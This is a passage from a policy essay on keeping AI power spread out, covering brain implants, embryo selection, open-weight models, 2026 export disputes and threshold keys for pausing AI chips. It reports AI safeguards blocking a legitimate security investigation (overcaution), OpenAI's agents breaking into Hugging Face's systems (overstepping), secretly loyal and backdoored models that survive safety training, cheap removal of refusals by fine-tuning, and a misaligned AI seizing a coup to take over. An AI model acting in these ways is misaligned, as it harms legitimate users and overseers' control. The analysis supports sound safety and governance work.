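Methods without surgery avoid that problem but are far less accurate. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), Meta researchers recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields. The system got 39% of words wrong on average. Healthy people who can type don't need the scanner, and The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that the system learns from typing, which the patients it is meant for cannot do.

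Some experiments on decoding speech that people hear may also overstate how much the software reads from the brain. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) shows that a common way of splitting the recordings reveals how long each word lasted, which is a clue to the word.

### Choosing and editing genes

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that he was not clever enough to solve the problem and that probably nobody alive is. In 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing human embryos. In his essay *New cause area*, he calls most methods of raising intelligence unpromising. He puts his hope in reprogenetics, which lets parents choose some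 of their future children's genes, though he acknowledges he is not a trained biologist.

Parents can already choose between embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants to give a score. If parents pick the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the expected gain over an average embryo is roughly:

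gain in IQ points = 15 × m × √(R²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the score predicts. Dividing by two accounts for siblings varying less than strangers. m is how many standard deviations above average the highest-scoring embryo is likely to be, which is about 1.5 for ten embryos and 2.5 for 100.

If the score predicts 5% of the differences, choosing from ten embryos gains about 3.7 points and choosing from 100 gains about 6. Real gains may be smaller, because these scores partly reflect family upbringing, which siblings share. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. Better scores would increase the gain, but most IVF patients have far fewer than 100 embryos.

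Such gains would not turn an ordinary child into a great scientist, but a five-point rise in the population average would nearly triple the number of people who score above 145. That rise would require almost everyone to have children through IVF.

Editing could go further because it is not limited to variants the parents carry. *How to Make Superbabies* lays out a technical plan for making many heritable edits at once. Any estimate of the gain is very uncertain. Researchers know that many variants are associated with intelligence, but they often don't know which of them cause it. Edits can also hit the wrong part of the genome, and a variant that helps one trait may harm another. Every developed country bans or tightly restricts such editing, according to Mother Jones (2026). He Jiankui edited embryos in China to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and a court sent him to prison for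 three years.

### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. CryptoSlate's *Buterin sees benefit of ‘uploading’ minds and need for open-source innovation* reports that Buterin is interested in this as a longer-term possibility. An emulated person could in principle run as fast as the hardware allowed, which is not possible with an implant.

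In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another team published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how neurons behave, such as the strength of many connections and the chemicals around them. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986, and decades later they still could not reproduce all of its behaviour in a computer.

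Emulation could also concentrate power. Whoever owned the computers could make thousands of copies of one obedient expert, and would then need few other people.

### Waiting for enhancement

These timetables are slow compared with the pace of AI. Neuralink will monitor each participant in its speech trial for harm for 12 months after surgery, and larger trials come after that. A reader commenting on Benson-Tilsen's essay objects that a genetically enhanced child born now would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen replies that getting the technology ten years sooner would still reduce the risk if dangerous AI is 40 or 50 years away. That is reasonable under that assumption, but most current forecasts leave much less time.

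Some advocates of enhancement also want a long halt to AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known supporters of a halt, think people should use the time to make humans smarter, so that those humans can solve alignment. A halt without such a plan might only postpone the problem. Smarter researchers could also build dangerous AI sooner, so the halt would have to last until they had finished the safety work.

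Buterin's proposed pause is much shorter. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, and he argues that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. One or two years might be long enough for an early trial of an implant, but not for a child to grow up. The genetic route would require governments to enforce a halt for a whole generation, while better algorithms and cheaper chips made violations easier to hide. It therefore depends on the kind of lasting global control that d/acc is supposed to make unnecessary.

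### Does a merged human still decide?

If an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices per second, a person who supplies ten bits per second can settle at most ten of them, or 1%. This could be enough if those ten are the important ones, as Drexler hopes they will be when leaders choose between an AI's suggestions. But the AI would have to pick which choices to show the person.

Shortening the exchange between a person and an AI to milliseconds would not help much, because people take about a fifth of a second to react to a light and far longer to weigh an argument. Buterin argues that frequent feedback makes people less inclined to hand over planning. That may be true, but only while the AI waits for their feedback, and a rival whose AI does not wait will act sooner.

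An interface that writes to the brain is more dangerous, because it could change the wishes that are supposed to guide the AI. Deep brain stimulation has made some Parkinson's patients impulsive or euphoric, and they did not always recognise the change. A person merged with an AI might likewise approve its plan because the AI had altered their judgement.

### Who owns the implant and the data

Even if a merged human stays in charge, enhancement spreads power only if many people can get it on fair terms. Price is the first obstacle. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (老孙去也, 2026) notes that the costs of surgery, maintenance and training for speech implants are still unresolved. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the American company Heliospect was charging up to $50,000 to screen 100 embryos. One insurance scheme in Shanghai already covers the Chinese glove system, but insurers are much less likely to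 pay for enhancing healthy people.

Genetic advantages could also last for generations. Scientific American's *Can CRISPR–Cas9 Boost Intelligence?* discusses the fear that the rich will use genetics to make their social position permanent, and responds that genes are reshuffled in each generation. This is only partly reassuring, because rich parents could pay for selection or editing again in each generation. The Berkeley Genomics Project says it wants the technology to be accessible, and public funding for everyone would be the most direct way to do that.

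An implant also leaves its user dependent on its maker. Around 2020, Second Sight stopped supporting the artificial retinas that more than 350 blind people had received. A person merged with an AI would also depend on the AI's owner. If a frontier lab runs the AI, the lab can change the model or switch it off.

Open hardware is the usual answer. Buterin supports cheap, open-source imaging tools that people could use for both medicine and brain-computer interfaces. If the designs are public, another company can repair the device, and experts can check what it records. But surgery still depends on hospitals and regulators, and if an open implant connects to a closed AI model, the lab that owns the model still controls the more powerful part of the system.

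Privacy is hard to protect because decoders need recordings of the user's brain activity. The software in Card and colleagues' study keeps recalibrating itself on this data, although the participant can turn on a privacy mode that stops the recording. *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication* (Goldman, 2025) describes a Stanford system that can detect inner speech, the words people think but don't say. The researchers also looked for thoughts they had not told participants to express, and found traces of numbers while participants silently counted shapes. To prevent unintended decoding, they designed a decoder that stays locked until the user thinks of a password. These protections work only if the company or government that controls the software leaves them in place.

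Some laws now protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. These rules limit what companies may do with recordings, but many of them rely on consent, and people may not be free to refuse. If implants ever make workers more productive, employers could prefer applicants who have them, and armies could order soldiers to accept them. Protecting people from that would take employment law and limits on military orders as well as privacy law.

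## Spreading access to AI: open weights, interoperability and required sharing

A lab can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it as long as they have a machine that can run it. Buterin makes his fullest case for spreading control of AI, as well as its use, in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*.

### Why leaders pull further ahead

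Buterin wants the progress that strong governments and companies produce, but he doesn't want any of them to dominate everyone else. He worries most about economies of scale. An organisation with twice a rival's resources can often make more than twice as much progress, then use the extra progress to get further ahead the next year.

Two things have historically held leaders back. Large organisations are slow, quarrelsome and hard to run from a distance. Technology also spreads, as employees change jobs, competitors take products apart and poor countries copy the methods of rich ones.

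Buterin thinks both are getting weaker. Automation lets a few people manage a very large operation, and companies can now sell the use of a product without giving customers any way to study or alter it. A factory owner who bought a steam engine could take it apart and build another, but hundreds of millions of people can use a chatbot without gaining any control over the model, which stays in the company's data centre.

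### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose a leader has 2 units of something that brings power, such as money or computers, and a follower has 1. The leader grows by 11% a year because of its size, and the follower by 10%. After one year they have 2.22 and 1.10, so the ratio between them has risen from 2.00 to 2.02. After a century at these rates, the leader is about five times as large as the follower.

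Now suppose the follower also closes 5% of the gap each year by learning from the leader. Before counting that learning, the gap at the end of the first year is 1.12, and 5% of that is 0.056. The follower ends the year with 1.156, and the ratio falls to 1.92.

The ratio never falls all the way to 1, because the leader still grows slightly faster. Let a be the number by which the leader's size multiplies each year (1.11), b the same number for the follower (1.10) and c the share of the gap that the follower closes. The ratio then settles at:

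long-run ratio = 1 + (a − b)(1 − c)/(ac)

| Leader's growth | Follower's own growth | Share of gap closed each year | Ratio after one year | Long-run ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10% | None | 2.02 | Grows without limit |
| 11% | 10% | 1% | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 11% | 10% | 5% | 1.92 | 1.17 |
| 100% | 90% | 1% | 2.08 | 5.95 |
| 100% | 90% | 5% | 2.00 | 1.95 |

Even a little diffusion of technology stops the leader from pulling away forever, but the same rate of diffusion leaves the leader much further ahead when growth is fast. If the follower closes 1% of the gap each year, the leader stays less than twice the follower's size in a slow-growing economy but can become nearly six times as large in a fast-growing one. If AI speeds up growth, technology will have to spread faster to preserve the present balance.

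The model does not include the possibility that leaders buy or attack their rivals, or the added risk of misuse from each follower who catches up.

### How far behind open models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models is the clearest measure of how fast AI spreads. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Epoch AI, which published the analysis, had found a three-month lag in October 2025.

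Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. These numbers show no steady trend. They also leave out models that labs have built but not released, so the distance to the true frontier is larger.

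Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate is based on METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The report finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

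Mozilla's figures show a shorter doubling time for open models than for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that forecast deserves little trust. In June, *Prediction* (2026), by the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the trend in one popular index, half in jest, and found that the gap would close around 3 December. On that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Open models seem to trail the frontier by roughly three to six months, without clearly catching up or falling further behind.

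The lag is longer in computer security. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's security index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have a somewhat longer head start than the general figures suggest.

### Adoption and its obstacles

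Many people already use open models. In August 2026, they made up eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter doesn't count people who go directly to a closed lab's own app, so its rankings overstate open models' share of use. In July, Mozilla estimated that open models handled about a third of real-world AI use but earned only 4% of the revenue.

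In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Developers most often complained about the cost of computers (27%), security and legal compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, blames the tools around the models rather than the models themselves.

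That is probably right for routine work, but the best closed models still had an advantage in expert work. Anthropic's Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3 on a test of professional tasks, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

Models labelled "open" are also less open than the label suggests. None of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla examined included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. People can modify such a model but can't rebuild it, so they depend on its developer for the next version. The developer may keep that version closed, especially if open models earn so little. Public funding is one way to avoid this dependence. A Swiss consortium, for example, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

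### Computers are harder to share than weights

A model's weights are useless without a computer that can run them. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, the model needs 550 gigabytes of memory, many times what a laptop has. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best able to run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Hospitals and universities can buy a server, and governments can pay for shared ones. Most other users of large open models will rent computers from a cloud company, which can cut them off much as a lab can.

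The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, thinks the economics of AI favour concentration. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he compares today's AI with the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Small, cheap personal computers later replaced those mainframes, but AI is moving in the opposite direction, because the known way to make it more intelligent is to use more computing power, data and electricity. Barak fears that the few who can afford these will capture all the value.

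Open weights only partly address Barak's concern, because a company with 1,000 times as many chips as a university can run 1,000 times as many copies of the same model. He says people can choose how to trade efficiency and safety against freedom, and he doesn't conclude that a government or a few labs should be in charge. But he leaves open how people would divide the computing power.

Distributed training would address the problem more directly, by letting people in many places pool their chips to build a model. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model this way across three continents, using a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a standard rule, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, which comes to about 6 × 10²² in total. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a closed model from 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, more than 8,000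 times as many.

Volunteers would need far more chips and much better ways of training over slow connections to compete with that. But better distributed training would also make it easier to cheat on the kind of pause in AI development that Buterin wants to keep available, because a pause is easiest to enforce when training needs a few enormous buildings.

### Making companies share

Access through open weights depends on developers choosing to publish them. Buterin also wants governments to promote the spread of technology, and cites the European Union's rule that phones must charge through USB-C. This is an interoperability mandate, which requires companies to make their products work with those of others. For AI, a legislature could require labs to let users move their conversation history and settings to a competitor, and to let rival assistants connect to the same email and calendar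 services.

Large companies can comply with interoperability rules slowly and in ways that few people find useful. The EU's Digital Markets Act required WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services from March 2024. The first two, both tiny, began connecting only in late 2025, and Signal, the best-known private messenger, refused to take part because it feared for its users' privacy. An interoperability mandate also does little to change the AI model itself. People who can take their history elsewhere can leave a bad provider more easily, but this helps them only if a better provider exists.

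The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "adversarial interoperability" for connecting a new product to an existing one without permission from the existing product's maker. Ad blockers do this, and so could a personal AI that rearranges a social network's feed in its user's interest. Developers can build such tools themselves, but they need legislators to protect them from lawsuits. Facebook sued Power Ventures, which let people see several social networks in one place, and in 2016 an American appeals court found that Power Ventures had broken a computer crime law by continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop. Letting an AI log in with its user's password also creates a security problem, because a website can't easily distinguish a helpful AI from a thief who has the same password.

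Knowledge also spreads when employees change jobs. California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, and some economists credit this for part of Silicon Valley's success. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all such clauses nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule and the commission later gave up its appeal. In Britain, according to *Business Insider*, Google DeepMind has used non-compete clauses to keep some AI researchers away from competitors for up to a year. Even with a ban, labs could offer employees valuable shares to stay or threaten to sue over trade secrets. Much of the knowledge would go from one rich lab to another.

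Buterin's most unusual suggestion is a tax that rises with how proprietary a product is and falls to zero if its maker shares the technology. He models it on the EU's carbon charge on imports. However, secrecy has no unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of carbon, and a lab might publish an obsolete model to qualify for the lower rate. He also mentions a tax under which owners of intellectual property declare its value and pay a percentage of that each year. At 5%, a lab that valued its model at $10 billion would owe $500 million a year. In the usual version, owners must also sell to anyone who offers the declared price, which would be reckless for a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

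Forced sharing may also discourage companies from inventing things, because their competitors get part of the reward. This is a serious drawback for most technologies, but slowing the leading company somewhat might be an advantage for the most dangerous AI capabilities, provided that investment doesn't move to a country without the rule.

### The disputes of 2026

The US government's June order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly access to a closed model can end. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day. The government never published the order, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

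Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis for the directive. The Act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had used this power fairly often to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

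None of this would have affected a hospital in Brazil that had downloaded an open model. That is a strong argument for open weights, particularly outside the United States. But if Fable had really been dangerous, the same order would have cut off access to it within hours.

The next dispute began in July, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several measures against Chinese models the year before, including a trade blacklist and an order making companies that hosted them liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared the measures would stifle innovation had blocked them all. Now senior officials discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers.

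The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays a *New York Times* investigation, says that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed the restrictions. On 24 July, many companies signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories include OpenAI but not Anthropic.

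Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He thinks a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not address his main fear, an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, because that government might never publish its best model. He thinks it also wouldn't stop terrorists, because it would be unlikely to apply to them. This is a good argument against a ban, whatever Anthropic's motives. Nvidia and Microsoft also had commercial motives, because they sell the chips and cloud services that people use to run open models.

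The White House backed down. Its voluntary scheme for reviewing new models explicitly exempts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that by mid-October the government had still not blacklisted any Chinese lab over distillation.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using it to copy Fable, while defending open weights in general (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Distillation matters for Buterin's argument because it undoes part of the control a lab keeps by selling a model's answers rather than the model itself. A customer who collects enough answers can build a similar model. Amodei says distillation can bring China within a few months of the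 American frontier but not past it, and he wants a crackdown on industrial-scale copying. The signatories of the July letter defend distillation as a common technique and want narrow laws against unlawful uses of it. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing past conversations in ways that could reveal the model's reasoning.

In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a manifesto called *The Future is for Everyone*. He called it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and defended distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

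Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), agrees with much of this argument but criticises Zuckerberg himself. He blames Zuckerberg more than anyone for turning an open web into closed social networks, and points out that Zuckerberg began warning about concentrated power just as Meta was losing the AI race. Meta had also released its Muse Spark model in April without its weights, according to Epoch AI's data. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it suggests that companies find openness most attractive when they are behind, so the owner of the strongest model at any given time is unlikely to give it away.

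### Releases that nobody can take back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. If testers find a month after release that the model can help design a virus, nobody can recall the model.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards cheaply. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Meta's Llama 2 chat models on one graphics chip for less than $200. Afterwards the largest model refused only about 1% of harmful requests and scored about as well as before on general capability tests.

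Developers may do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous biology out of a small model's training data without harming its general abilities. The model then withstood 10,000 steps of further training designed to teach it that material. But the filtering gave no protection when a user supplied the dangerous information in a prompt, and an AI that can search the internet may find it without a user's help.

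The companies behind the July letter accept that modified models are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway and that defenders need something comparable. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, provided an example that month after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, but according to Brookings, safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated studying an exploit like launching one. A compressed version of Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did help, though it would presumably have helped an attacker just as readily.

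Amodei doubts that wide access generally favours defenders. He thinks a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years to deploy. His distinction between biology and other fields fits the evidence better than a general rule about openness. A software maker can repair a flaw and send the patch to everyone, but installing air filters in every school would take much longer, even with wide access to AI.

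He proposes compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities before the release of any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. Less capable models would be exempt. The signatories ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. But whoever runs the tests and decides what counts as a failure would hold real central authority, even if only over a few models, and should have to publish their reasons and face appeals.

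### Delayed release

Developers could delay publishing any capabilities that are too dangerous to release now but will spread eventually. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, set out the reasoning in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. At first, a new capability is so expensive that only a few labs have it. Then costs fall and many others can reproduce it. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to strengthen society's defences. She thinks trying to stop the capability from spreading at all would require increasingly intrusive controls, because officials would have to police ever smaller amounts of computing power.

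The buffer now lasts about three to seven months. That is long enough to fix many software flaws, but too short to develop and test a vaccine or to bring the new American rules on synthetic DNA fully into force. Most biological defences will come too late if governments start work on them only once an open model can help a terrorist.

A longer delay gives them more time but leaves everyone outside the leading labs further behind. If task length keeps doubling at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is 2^(delay/doubling time):

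| Delay before release | Leader's advantage if task length doubles every 5.5 months | If it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 4.5 times | 16 times |
| 24 months | 21 times | 256 times |

A fixed delay concentrates more power as progress speeds up, although a lab whose models can do tasks 16 times as long isn't 16 times as powerful. It would make sense to delay only models that fail a test for a particular danger, and only until the relevant defence is in place.

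Delays also need an end date, or the weights may never be published. Some software companies already use licences that make their code open source automatically after up to four years. A lab could make a similar promise for weights, with an independent body able to postpone publication if it found a specific danger. The lab could also split the weights among several keyholders. So far labs have mostly decided for themselves when to publish. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages over nine months in 2019, and in August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of what Musk called its best model of 2024.

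A lab achieves little by delaying publication of a model if another lab publishes an equally capable one sooner. If nine labs wait a year and the tenth publishes after three months, the buffer is three months. Since Chinese companies publish the best open models, Amodei says testing would have to include China. He thinks the Chinese government might agree to limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons because it has as much to fear from them.

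The United States is meanwhile lengthening the buffer without China's agreement. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. On 19 November a new rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Z.ai's next model, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and Moonshot could take a year or more between releases instead of six months (EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026)). Such delays would give defenders more time, but one government would be deciding how long everyone else must wait.

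## Dividing control over the most powerful AI systems

A lab that delays the release of a dangerous model still has access to it, and so does any government that can give the lab orders. The delay protects people from terrorists, but not from the lab or that government. Several proposals would therefore divide control of the strongest AI, so that nobody could use it to seize power, or keep it running in an emergency, without other people's consent.

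### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought, describes three risk factors for a coup in which AI replaces soldiers and officials: AI loyal to a single leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

An army of machines that obeys only the head of state has no soldiers who might refuse an order. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, adds that full automation removes the employees who could tell the public about an illegal task.

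Someone at an AI lab could train a model to be secretly loyal to them while it seems to serve its users, and this could be hard to notice. If AI then does most of the work of building the next model, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, and into the systems of any army or ministry that buys the product. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switched on, and standard safety training failed to remove it.

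Auditors have had some success at finding hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. An outside auditor therefore probably needs much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. A real plotter would also hide a model's secret loyalty more carefully than researchers setting a test.

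A few people with exclusive access to far better AI than everyone else could use it to plan a coup, break into military networks and design weapons before anyone had a defence. Davidson and colleagues want labs to share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, tell outsiders what their models can do, and train models to refuse to help with a coup, even if the order comes from the lab's own leaders. They also want audits for hidden loyalties and computer security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with a model. They want governments to require these safeguards and set rules for their own use of AI.

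Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the case for these measures rests on reasoning about AI that may soon exist. Plotters might be foolish to trust their AI, but a comment on *ai enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a further reason for concern. Plotters would have to give the AI great power and could not easily use other people to supervise it, so an attempted human coup could give a misaligned AI its chance to take over.

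### Sharing a key

The simplest form of threshold control uses digital signatures, which only the owner of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A machine can require a valid signature from each of three keyholders before it runs.

Secret sharing divides one key instead. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For example, to share the number 7 among three keyholders, someone could draw a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. The line's heights after one, two and three steps are 10, 13 and 16, and each keyholder gets one of those points. Any two keyholders can reconstruct the line and follow it back to 7. One keyholder alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point could start at any height. Requiring three keyholders means using a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in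 which a single share reveals nothing at all about the secret.

When keyholders combine their shares to rebuild a key, whoever controls the computer they use could copy the key. Threshold signatures avoid this because each keyholder uses a share to make part of a signature, and the parts form a complete signature without anyone rebuilding the key.

The internet already depends on a form of divided control. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the master key for the address system at two guarded sites. Each site has seven trusted volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must attend before staff can use the key. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a signing ceremony, where the key is used, for several days because a safe would not open. The delay caused no disruption because ICANN schedules the ceremonies well before they are needed.

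### Buterin's hardware pause

Buterin would apply threshold control to the chips that run AI. Manufacturers would put a small, secure component in every industrial AI chip, though not in laptops or phones. The chip would stop unless the component received signatures once a week from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the three bodies could not keep one company's chips running while stopping the rest. Buterin suggests that chips could also require a mathematical proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. That would prevent the three bodies from secretly sending the signatures to a favoured customer.

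Buterin would use this switch to cut computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if near-superintelligent AI started doing things that risked a catastrophe. He expects the scheme to have little effect on developers until then. He also thinks the inconvenience of going online every week would be useful, because it would discourage governments from extending the rule to consumer devices.

James Petrie had proposed something similar in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024), but with a regulator that licenses chips separately. Such a regulator could stop one illegal data centre while leaving hospitals running, but it could also use licences to favour its allies and punish its opponents. Buterin gives up the ability to target a single offender to prevent this abuse, which makes his switch fairer but much more disruptive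 to use.

Better algorithms would gradually undo the cut in computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, developers could make up for a 90% cut in 27 months and a 99% cut in 53 months. Progress might be slower during a pause, since research also needs computing power, or faster if AI does the research. A 90% cut would therefore probably hold for about one or two years at most.

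### Captured or blocked

In Buterin's design, AI needs signatures to keep running, so any one body can start a pause by refusing to sign. The system fails through capture if enough keyholders sign when they ought to stop, perhaps because a lab has bribed them. It also fails if too many refuse without good reason, because the world then loses most of its AI.

Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of being captured and a 10% chance of refusing wrongly, independently of the others. A three-of-three rule is captured only if all three are, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.1%. It is blocked if even one refuses, with a probability of 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. Under a two-of-three rule, either failure takes at least two keyholders:

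3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

| Signatures needed | Captured | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 10% |
| Two of two | 1% | 19% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With these numbers, three-of-three is better if a missed pause would do more than nine times as much harm as an unnecessary one. That seems likely if the missed pause could end in human extinction and the unnecessary one lasts a week. It is less obvious if a hostile government could use its veto to keep the world's AI switched off for a year.

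If starting a pause instead required all three signatures, the rule would almost never cause an unnecessary pause, but it would fail to stop AI in 27% of emergencies.

Weekly renewal also creates a risk of accidental shutdown. If each body has a one-in-1,000 chance of missing a week's deadline through a technical fault, a rule requiring all three signatures has a 14% chance of causing an accidental shutdown within a year. Requiring only two of the three reduces that chance to about 0.02%. Buterin could keep his three signatures and avoid most of these accidents by letting chips run for a few weeks after a missed deadline, but this would make an emergency stop slower.

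All of these figures apply to keyholders who act independently. Suppose instead that one event, such as pressure from a superpower, might decide what all three do, while each keyholder's own chance of failure stays at 10%.

| Chance that one event decides for all three | Three of three: captured | Three of three: blocked | Two of three: captured or blocked (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 27% | 2.8% |
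| 20% | 2.1% | 24% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 19% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A 20% chance of a shared cause makes capture about 20 times as likely under the three-of-three rule. If the keyholders always act together, having three gives no more protection than having one.

Something like this happened in 2022 to Ronin, a network for moving cryptocurrency. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine keys. One company, Sky Mavis, held four, and another organisation had temporarily let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf and never withdrew the permission. North Korean hackers broke into Sky Mavis, got the five signatures they needed and stole about $600 million.

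International bodies could fail in the same way, since many rely on the same few governments for money and appointments. It would help if the keyholders had different funders, home countries and computer systems. They should also avoid relying on the same AI model for advice about whether to pause.

### A switch for two superpowers

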